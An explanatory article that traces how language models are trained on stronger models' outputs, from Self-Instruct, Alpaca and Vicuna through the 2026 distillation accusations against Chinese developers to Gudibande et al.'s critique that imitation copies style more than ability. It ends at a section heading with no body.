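# Training language models on a stronger model's outputs: Self-Instruct, Alpaca, Vicuna and the "False Promise" critique

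## How a model is trained on generated answers, and what Self-Instruct did

Developers can train one language model on another model's text. In the simplest version, a developer collects requests, has a capable model answer them, and trains a weaker model to reproduce the answers. The practice spread in the spring of 2023, when two small open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, seemed to come close to OpenAI's ChatGPT after training runs that cost a few hundred dollars. Within months, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues argued that such models copy ChatGPT's style but gain little of its ability. The dispute is over how much a few tens of thousands of example answers can add to a model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

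### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. A model that has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions is a base model. The base model discussed here is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

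A base model continues documents. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", it may write "Lima", or it may write four more quiz questions, since many web pages are lists of quiz questions. A user who gets more questions can't tell from them whether the model could have answered correctly.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on pairs of prompts and answers. The task is still to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the answer count. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

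L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss and a badly wrong one adds a lot. Suppose the training answer is "Lima" followed by the special marker that ends a text, and the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.5 and the end marker 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.6. More than nine tenths of that drop comes from the end marker, so the model has learned much more about when to stop than about Peru.

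*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction data, applies the same rule to whole conversations by counting only the assistant's turns in the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that prompts are usually ignored because the model should learn to respond to questions, and training it to predict them wastes effort and encourages memorization. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), however, warns that giving prompts zero weight may leave a model worse at handling unfamiliar ones, and that giving answers full weight may make it overfit to common patterns in them. The paper proposes separate, adjustable weights for the two.

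### Imitation and knowledge distillation

The loss does not depend on who wrote the answers. When a model writes them, that model is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Imitation here means SFT of a student on text from a stronger teacher whose weights and token probabilities are hidden, as they are from paying customers of a commercial model. Companies and news reports usually call this distillation, but the older technique of that name needs much more access to the teacher.

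Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network (the student) on the full set of probabilities that a large network (the teacher) assigned to the possible answers. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is much more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot, so the student can learn from these probabilities which classes the teacher treats as similar. For each prediction, the student minimizes −Σₖ q(k) log p(k), where q(k) and p(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to class k. In ordinary training, q would be 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others.

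Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognize handwritten digits, and it made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained normally, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one bias term, which they tuned on the test set, the smaller network recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network had given to "3" for images of other digits.

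A student that receives only text gets none of this directly. How much does it lose? Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out the connection for machine translation. They first had the student match the teacher's probabilities word by word. Then they wrote down a more ambitious target, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities over entire sentences:

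L = −Σ q(sentence | source) log p(sentence | source)

The sum has a term for every possible translation, which is far too many to compute. So they replaced the teacher's whole distribution with the best single translation the teacher could find in a limited search. The loss then becomes −log p of that translation, which is the SFT loss on a text the teacher wrote. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, describes the method as two steps: the teacher translates the training sentences, and the student trains on the result.

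A single translation only roughly approximates the teacher's distribution over possible translations. On the German–English data, it accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Even so, training on the teacher's text beat word-by-word matching of probabilities on English to German and did about as well on Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

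If the teacher's answers are random samples from its distribution, the SFT loss averaged over many samples approaches the full sentence-level loss above, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. With unlimited teacher text, a large enough student could therefore in principle learn everything that the probabilities contain. In practice, the text is always limited. Kim and Rush had about four million English–German sentence pairs for a single task, while the chatbot datasets of 2023 had only tens of thousands of examples to cover every kind of request.

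### The Self-Instruct pipeline

Someone also has to write the requests. In December 2022, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed how to get both requests and answers from a base model, starting from 175 tasks they wrote by hand, each with one instruction and one worked example. A base model does not follow instructions, so they could not just tell GPT-3 to invent new ones. Instead, they laid out every step as an unfinished document for the model to complete.

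To get new instructions, Self-Instruct gave GPT-3 a prompt that began "Come up with a series of tasks", listed eight numbered instructions and broke off at the ninth. GPT-3 then continued the list. Six of the eight examples came from the human-written seeds and two from instructions GPT-3 had generated in earlier rounds, a mixture meant to keep the results varied.

A second prompt had GPT-3 label each new instruction as a classification task (one with a small, fixed set of possible answers) or not. The prompt showed 31 seed instructions labeled yes or no, followed by the new instruction with its label left blank. In the third step, GPT-3 at first wrote a concrete input for each instruction and then the output, which gave lopsided data for classification tasks. Given a task such as detecting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote sentences without any. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the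 order for classification tasks, so that GPT-3 first wrote the possible labels and then an input to fit each of them. All other tasks kept the input-first order, and where an instruction needed no input, GPT-3 went straight to the output.

Finally, Self-Instruct filtered the new instructions, adding one to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so the filter removes near-copies but not paraphrases that use different words. The score is twice the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the total number of words in the two texts. For example, "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a funny poem about the sea" have seven words each and share six in order (write, a, poem, about, the, sea). Their score is 12/14, or 0.86, so the filter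 rejects the second instruction if the first is already in the pool. "Compose a few lines of verse on the ocean" shares only "a" and "the" with the first instruction, so it scores 4/16, or 0.25, and is accepted, although the task is the same.

Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not handle, as well as duplicate examples and examples with the same input but different outputs. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, each consisting of an input and its output. The outputs averaged 19 words. Generating the data cost about $600.

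Much of the generated data was wrong. For example, GPT-3 answered the instruction "What is your salary?" with a snippet of Python code. One Self-Instruct author checked a random sample of 200 examples and judged that 92% of the instructions were valid tasks, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and 54% of the examples were sound in every field.

### What GPT-3 gained

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this material through OpenAI's paid service, counting only the answer tokens in the training loss. This cost $338. They tested the resulting model on 119 tasks it had not trained on, with 100 examples of each, from a collection of language tasks called Super-NaturalInstructions. They scored its answers against reference answers using ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100. They mainly compared it with InstructGPT-001, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned from GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations.

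| Model | Training after pretraining | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-LM | none | 11 billion | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 | none | 175 billion | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | data from T0, an earlier instruction-trained model | 175 billion | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | its own Self-Instruct data | 175 billion | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's human-written data | 175 billion | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks | 175 billion | 49.5 |
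| GPT-3 | Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct data | 175 billion | 51.6 |

GPT-3 was both teacher and student, with no stronger model involved. The only outside help was 175 seed tasks and some filtering rules. GPT-3 therefore already had whatever it needed to do these tasks before the fine-tuning began, and the rise from 6.8 to 39.9 is not the enormous gain in ability it appears to be.

Wang and colleagues' own observations explain most of the low starting score. They found that plain GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop when it should have. Their test allowed outputs of up to 1,024 tokens and used no stop sequence, a string that would have cut the output off. Under ROUGE-L, the extra words sharply lower the score. Many of the benchmark's tasks are classification tasks, where the right answer may be a single word, and a model that gives that word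 followed by 99 others scores about 2 out of 100. T5-LM, another base model with a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, scores almost four times as high in the same table, which would be hard to explain if the score measured what the two models know.

We can't tell from these scores how many of the 33 points come from stopping and how many from addressing the instruction. Both are habits of response, though, and neither requires new knowledge. Around four in ten outputs were unacceptable in the quality check, so the data would have been a poor source of facts, but it was good enough to show that a brief reply follows an instruction and that nothing follows the reply. Wang and colleagues make a similar point, noting that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct.

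For a second test, closer to ordinary use, the authors wrote 252 new instructions on topics such as email, social media and programming, and rated the answers themselves on a four-step scale. If the top two grades count as acceptable, the self-trained GPT-3's share of acceptable answers came within five percentage points of InstructGPT-001's. It was also well ahead of the GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, although that model had scored almost ten points higher on the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark. Having the authors grade answers to their own questions is not ideal, but two raters agreed fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.81), and some tasks needed expertise that hired raters would have lacked.

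The trained model's failures are as informative as its average performance, because they show that it could respond like an assistant without being able to do the task. When asked to make "David wears a hat everyday" alliterate by substituting synonyms, it returned the sentence without using any. When asked to translate a formula of first-order logic into English, it wrote a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

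Wang and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes and found that adding more data of the same kind barely helped after 16,000 instructions. They conjectured that language models, especially large ones, already learn a lot about instructions during pretraining, and that the later training only adjusts them lightly. Others soon called a similar view the superficial alignment hypothesis.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the generated instructions and inputs but had a stronger model, InstructGPT-003, rewrite all the outputs. This later OpenAI model had also been trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and it was clearly better than GPT-3 at following instructions. The revised paper, which they presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2023, reports that GPT-3 trained on the rewritten outputs did 10% better than GPT-3 trained on its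 own. This experiment was imitation in the strict sense, because it trained a model on a stronger model's outputs. Alpaca, a much smaller model released in March 2023, had already been trained on outputs from the same InstructGPT model.

The experiment cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for the 10% gain. InstructGPT-003 may have passed on some skill that GPT-3 lacked, or it may only have replaced many bad answers with good ones. In the second case, careful human editors might have achieved as much, and GPT-3 would again have been learning to use skills it already had.

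## The case that a stronger model's outputs carry its abilities

Wang and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 had learned new skills from a stronger model's answers or had merely seen fewer bad ones. The results from Alpaca and Vicuna in March 2023 seemed to support the first explanation. Both models were attempts at broad imitation, which aims to match the teacher model on every kind of request.

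### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* describes a model that Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues built at Stanford. They gave the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct to text-davinci-003 (which Wang and colleagues call InstructGPT-003) and had it write new instructions and answer them. This simplified version of the Self-Instruct pipeline produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had just released to researchers. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

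Five student authors blindly compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, on the user-oriented instructions from the Self-Instruct study. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the authors because Alpaca was small and had trained on little data. With 179 comparisons, however, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly lie between about 43% and 58%. The test rules out a large difference in these raters' preferences, but not a modest one.

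Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test might be too small and too uniform. They also noticed that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, apparently more often than its teacher. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974.

The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from five universities, also objected that good chatbots could all answer the questions in Alpaca's test well, so people would struggle to tell them apart. For their own model, they collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Real users had written the requests, and many of the conversations ran over several turns. The team also raised the maximum length of a training example from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300 using discounted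 spare computing capacity, compared with around $1,000 at the normal price.

To test Vicuna, the team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write questions in eight categories, including roleplay, estimation, coding and math, and picked ten from each. For every question, GPT-4 read Vicuna's answer alongside another model's and scored both out of 10, so each model could earn at most 800 points.

| Compared with | Other model's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the other's |
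|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (Vicuna's base model) | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The team's headline claim that Vicuna has 90% of ChatGPT's quality comes from the last row. But on this scale even LLaMA-13B, with no instruction training, averaged 6.4 out of 10, so a ratio of totals makes any two models look close. The share of the gap closed is more informative. It is the student's gain over its base model divided by the teacher's lead over that base model. ChatGPT's total is 180 points above LLaMA's, and Vicuna's total of 638 is 125 points above it, so Vicuna closed 69% of the gap. If we instead use the 694 that Vicuna scored against LLaMA, the share is just over 100%. GPT-4 evidently marked Vicuna more harshly when comparing it with a better answer, so the totals do not share one fixed scale, and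 the true share could be well below or above either figure.

The Vicuna team labeled its evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and called for more rigorous work. The team found that GPT-4 was not very good at judging math and coding answers. Vicuna was weak at math and reasoning, so GPT-4's judgments were least reliable in math, one of the areas where Vicuna most needed checking.

Even so, the comparison with Alpaca supports the idea that a better teacher produces a better student. The two 13-billion-parameter models had the same base, and Vicuna's teacher was the newer ChatGPT. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers on more than 90% of the questions. But Vicuna's training data also had longer examples and real users' requests, and the team did not test how much each difference contributed.

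### What people concluded in 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued from Alpaca that any company selling sufficiently wide access to its model was giving the model away. A competitor could collect enough questions and answers to make a near-copy without repeating the work that went into the original's fine-tuning data. A court might stop the competitor from selling the copy, though nobody had tested this, and the copy's weights could still spread through file sharing. He expected AI companies to stay profitable only if they had some advantage besides their models' abilities, kept inputs and outputs away from customers, or could sue imitators successfully.

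Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the competitor already has a strong base model and copies the expensive shaping that comes afterwards. Alpaca fits this description. According to the Vicuna Team, pretraining its base model, LLaMA 7B, took 82,000 GPU-hours, while the Stanford fine-tuning run took 24. On this argument, a few thousand answers only need to show a capable base model how to use what it has in the way the teacher does, without containing everything the teacher knows. In theory a perfect copy would take unlimited samples, but Alpaca's apparent draw with its teacher suggested that 52,000 examples might come close for practical purposes.

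A Google employee reached a similar conclusion in a leaked memo, which the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published in May 2023 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat is a business advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Fortune (2023) identified the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had published the memo within Google in early April. Sernau wrote that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He thought the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that customers would not pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good.

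Sernau cited Vicuna as evidence, although he considered its evaluation suspect, along with Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley. In one test, human raters preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. That figure includes ties, and raters preferred ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala. Sernau attributed only part of the progress to imitation, and much of it to the leak of LLaMA's weights and to LoRA, a technique that makes fine-tuning much cheaper by training a compact update to a model's weights. SemiAnalysis said it disagreed with the memo.

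OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research. The Vicuna Team trained its model on conversations that other people had posted, released the weights for noncommercial use, and kept the dataset private. OpenAI's ban shows that the company thought imitation worth preventing, though a company might reasonably forbid imitation without knowing how well it works.

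### The dispute over Chinese developers

By 2026 the argument had moved from academic chatbots to some leading AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If companies with so much less computing power can stay close to the frontier, access to American models' outputs is an obvious possible explanation.

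In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of systematically collecting answers from its Claude models, in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

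MiniMax's quick switch is good evidence that its staff valued a better teacher model. Anthropic went further, writing that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But its figures measure only how much text the companies collected. Measuring what they gained from it would require training the same base model with and without Claude's outputs, and Anthropic reported no such comparison. It also has an interest in the answer, because it sells Claude and supports US export controls on advanced chips, and it argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as a sign that those controls have failed.

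Some of the traffic did not involve imitation. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which is useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Claude would have supplied the scores, and DeepSeek's model would not have had to reproduce Claude's text. Anthropic also says that labs collect tasks to use in reinforcement learning. Such training may improve a model a great deal, but that wouldn't show what SFT on a teacher's answers can do. Other requests are closer to the 2023 experiments. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, and a student can train directly on that reasoning.

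In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, although that is almost three times the number of examples used to train Alpaca. In 2023, that much data had seemed enough to match a teacher model.

Lambert took the other two campaigns more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the SFT data for Olmo 3. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, particularly in areas where a company had not yet built its own training process, but he doubted the data was crucial. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, and the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning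 on answers they generate themselves.

In a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of industrial-scale distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) to the three Anthropic had already accused. The agencies made the much stronger claim that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and had significantly shortened development times and cut costs. They called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained from American models.

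The agencies named many of the teacher and student models. For example, they wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also listed GPT-5 among the models whose outputs helped to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. At most, its outputs could have gone into later versions.

The timing of Chinese progress also fits poorly with the claim that distillation explains most of it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a US think tank that shares the agencies' concern, gives rough scores from an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", when most of that narrowing had already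 happened. By November 2025, after a year of alleged large-scale distillation, the gap had grown again to about 9 points. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. But Chinese developers may have done earlier, undocumented training on American outputs, and the gap might have grown further without the campaigns. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate homegrown progress from gains due to distillation.

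Chinese sources show more directly what developers do with the outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a November story, which AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In another, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on the plans to do the same. This second project is task-specific imitation, which teaches a student one kind of task. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal is that a company pays for an expensive answer once and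 can reuse it many times. Reuters concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in cheaper models but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, which is a much more limited claim than Yudkowsky's.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much the practice matters. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Anthropic acknowledges that it is one, and that leading companies routinely train smaller models on their own larger ones. This supports the case for transfer, since companies would be unlikely to keep doing it if the smaller models gained nothing. However, a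 company using its own model as the teacher can train on that model's token probabilities as well as its text.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that text from frontier models gives a student an efficient start in learning to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. A White House memorandum from April held that distilled models appear comparable to the original on select benchmarks but fall short of its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A student that outperforms its teacher, though, probably learned part of the skill somewhere else.

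Recent restrictions might provide a better test. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new measures had cut the data collected from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. If that data was the main source of Chinese companies' progress, losing it should slow them down. But other teacher models remain available. According to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026), Moonshot has already begun to replace Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with those of their American rivals.

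## The case that imitation copies style: Gudibande et al.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) was the main reply to Alpaca and Vicuna. Seven of its eight authors had made Koala, a similar chatbot from Berkeley that Sernau cited in his memo. They trained a series of students on ChatGPT's answers and compared them with ChatGPT and with the students' base models. Human raters thought the best students were competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests with right and wrong answers, those students did no better than their base models.

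### The experiment

The students were GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. The training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The authors varied the model and the amount of data separately so they could compare the benefit of more imitation data with that of a better base model.

For broad imitation, Gudibande et al. built a dataset called ShareGPT-Mix without sending any requests to OpenAI. It held about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published research collection, and 10,000 exchanges between people and ChatGPT bots on Discord. The prompts were varied, and a typical one had only 8% similarity to its closest match in the dataset on BLEU, a measure of shared wording, compared with 61% in Super-NaturalInstructions. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT prompts, 31% asked for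 a piece of writing, 16% were general questions and 16% concerned code.

For task-specific imitation, the authors chose Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions such as who sang a particular song. They took ten questions with answers from its validation set, then repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of the ten and asked for similar questions with answers of just a few words. The resulting dataset, NQ-synthetic, has 6,000 question-answer pairs.

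About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad students with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. Three workers judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and could pick a winner or call a tie. The comparison excluded coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably.

They also ran three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems and checks the model's code by running it. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches one on a list, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation.

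### High ratings and flat benchmarks

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the 13B student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Like Koala's figure, this one includes ties. GPT-4, used as a second judge, favored ChatGPT slightly more but showed the same trends. Ratings soon stopped rising with more data but kept rising with the size of the base model.

On MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, broad imitation did not improve the students' scores, and more data sometimes lowered them. To find out what the students had learned, Gudibande and colleagues compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on several features of style. Because ChatGPT's own answers vary, they also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a practical upper limit on how closely a student could match ChatGPT.

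The last column below gives the share of the gap closed, the measure used earlier for Vicuna, with the second ChatGPT answer as the teacher.

| Feature of the answer | LLaMA | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Share of the gap closed at 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
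| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Most of the change had already happened by 20 million tokens, and the authoritative tone was complete by then.

The same measure gives very different results on Natural Questions. LLaMA 13B scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31, a gap of 11 points. The student trained on ShareGPT-Mix scored 15, further from ChatGPT than where it started, so its share of the gap closed is (15 − 20)/11, or −45%. The student trained on NQ-synthetic scored 27 and closed 64% of the gap.

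The revised version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024) adds a summarization task. The task-specific student models were trained on ChatGPT's summaries of Reddit posts and tested on news articles. Their summaries were scored with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Test | Base model | Base score | Broad imitation | Task-specific imitation | ChatGPT | Share closed, broad | Share closed, task-specific |
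|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | −50% | 36% |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | −45% | 64% |
| News summaries | LLaMA 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 | 37% | 40% |
| News summaries | LLaMA 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 27% | 50% |

The revised paper still states that broad imitation failed to improve any benchmark tested, but these summarization scores contradict that. At 7B, the student trained on broad imitation data gained almost as much as the one trained only on summaries. ROUGE-1 scores are higher for summaries of the right length and form, so the gain may be mostly stylistic.

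"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" illustrates the problem with a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT's mostly correct answer explains that actor-critic methods add a "critic", a network that stabilizes learning by estimating how good a situation is. The student model's answer has the same layout, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. But it describes REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. A reader who doesn't know the subject would have little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer. The example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such answers occur.

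### Why raters missed the errors

Gudibande et al. concluded that crowd workers who lack expertise or time are easily fooled by confident, well-organized answers. *Style Over Substance* (2023) supports this conclusion with a more direct test, in which human and AI judges compared answers with known faults. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers with several minor factual errors received an Elo rating of 1206, while short, correct answers received 1096, a gap that corresponds to the flawed answers winning about 65% of the time. GPT-4 sometimes preferred answers with major errors to short, correct ones even after identifying the errors. The crowd workers did little fact-checking. Experts checked more, though imperfectly, and were the least biased toward long answers.

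*How Far Can Camels Go?* found a similar bias when it trained LLaMA 13B on a dozen datasets and had GPT-4 compare each student's answers with those of text-davinci-003. A student's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different words in its answers. The student trained on ShareGPT conversations won 70.5% of its comparisons. Another, trained on human-written worked solutions, won only 6%, although it solved 40% of the problems on a school mathematics test, compared with 27% for the ShareGPT student.

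Therefore, neither high ratings nor the preference tests behind Alpaca and Vicuna can establish that a student has its teacher's abilities. The ratings still have value, because base models often fail to follow instructions at all, and a student that stays on topic and organizes its answer is more useful for many of the things people ask of a chatbot.

### Pretraining as the source of knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues explain their results by the difference in scale between pretraining and imitation. They argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a small set of answers could not make up the difference. Their largest dataset had 150 million tokens, while Meta pretrained LLaMA 13B on a trillion, almost 7,000 times as many. In their view, a little fine-tuning mainly trains a model to use knowledge it already has. To match ChatGPT broadly from a weak base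 model, a developer would need an extremely large and varied dataset, much closer in size to the pretraining data.

Gudibande et al. also warn that imitation can do harm, citing a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. As The Decoder reported, Schulman described a training example that asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model has already learned this fact, the example trains it to state what it has learned. Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". If the model has never encountered the film, the example can train it to make up answers, even though "Solo" is correct. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca method, would therefore hallucinate more often.

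Leo Gao had worked out the underlying mathematics in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, which is about models that copy people. Suppose the teacher knows a fact h and the student doesn't. The student can't condition its answer on h, so the best it can do is to average over the possibilities, weighted by its own beliefs:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here P(x | h) is the probability that someone who knows h would write the text x. Sampling from P(x) is the same as guessing h at random and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. For example, a student might give the correct film title a probability of 50% and split the rest among wrong titles. The teacher always states the title without adding "I'm not sure", so the student minimizes its loss by doing the same, even though it will be wrong half the time.

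Schulman's remedy was to train the model on answers that admit uncertainty or challenge a false premise, then use reinforcement learning to teach it when to give them. Copying a teacher's admissions of ignorance would not be enough, because they reflect gaps in the teacher's knowledge, and the student has more gaps.

Gudibande and colleagues did not test this argument, and their Natural Questions scores could not have confirmed it, because exact matching gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A student model that guesses more often is not penalized and is sometimes right, so more guessing might account for some of the gain from NQ-synthetic.

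### What the authors grant

Gudibande et al. still accept that imitation works for specific tasks, and that students pick up ChatGPT's habit of avoiding toxic text and refusing questionable requests. *How Far Can Camels Go?* found that this habit can go too far. Given prompts designed to draw out hateful text, LLaMA 13B produced toxic text 83% of the time, compared with 28% for ChatGPT and 2.5% for the student trained on ShareGPT conversations. The paper suggests that its students may have learned to refuse almost all such prompts, while OpenAI's models balanced refusal with helpfulness.

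Gudibande and colleagues also think imitation is very effective for a developer who has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying people to write training answers. If two companies have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's persona and behavior. A company whose only advantage is its own fine-tuning data is therefore vulnerable. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about Alpaca. Gudibande and colleagues disagree more clearly with Sernau, since they expect companies with much better base models to keep their lead.

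Gudibande et al. call imitation "a false promise" in their 2023 abstract. In the 2024 version, they more mildly describe it as useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but well short of its full promise.

### Problems with the Natural Questions result

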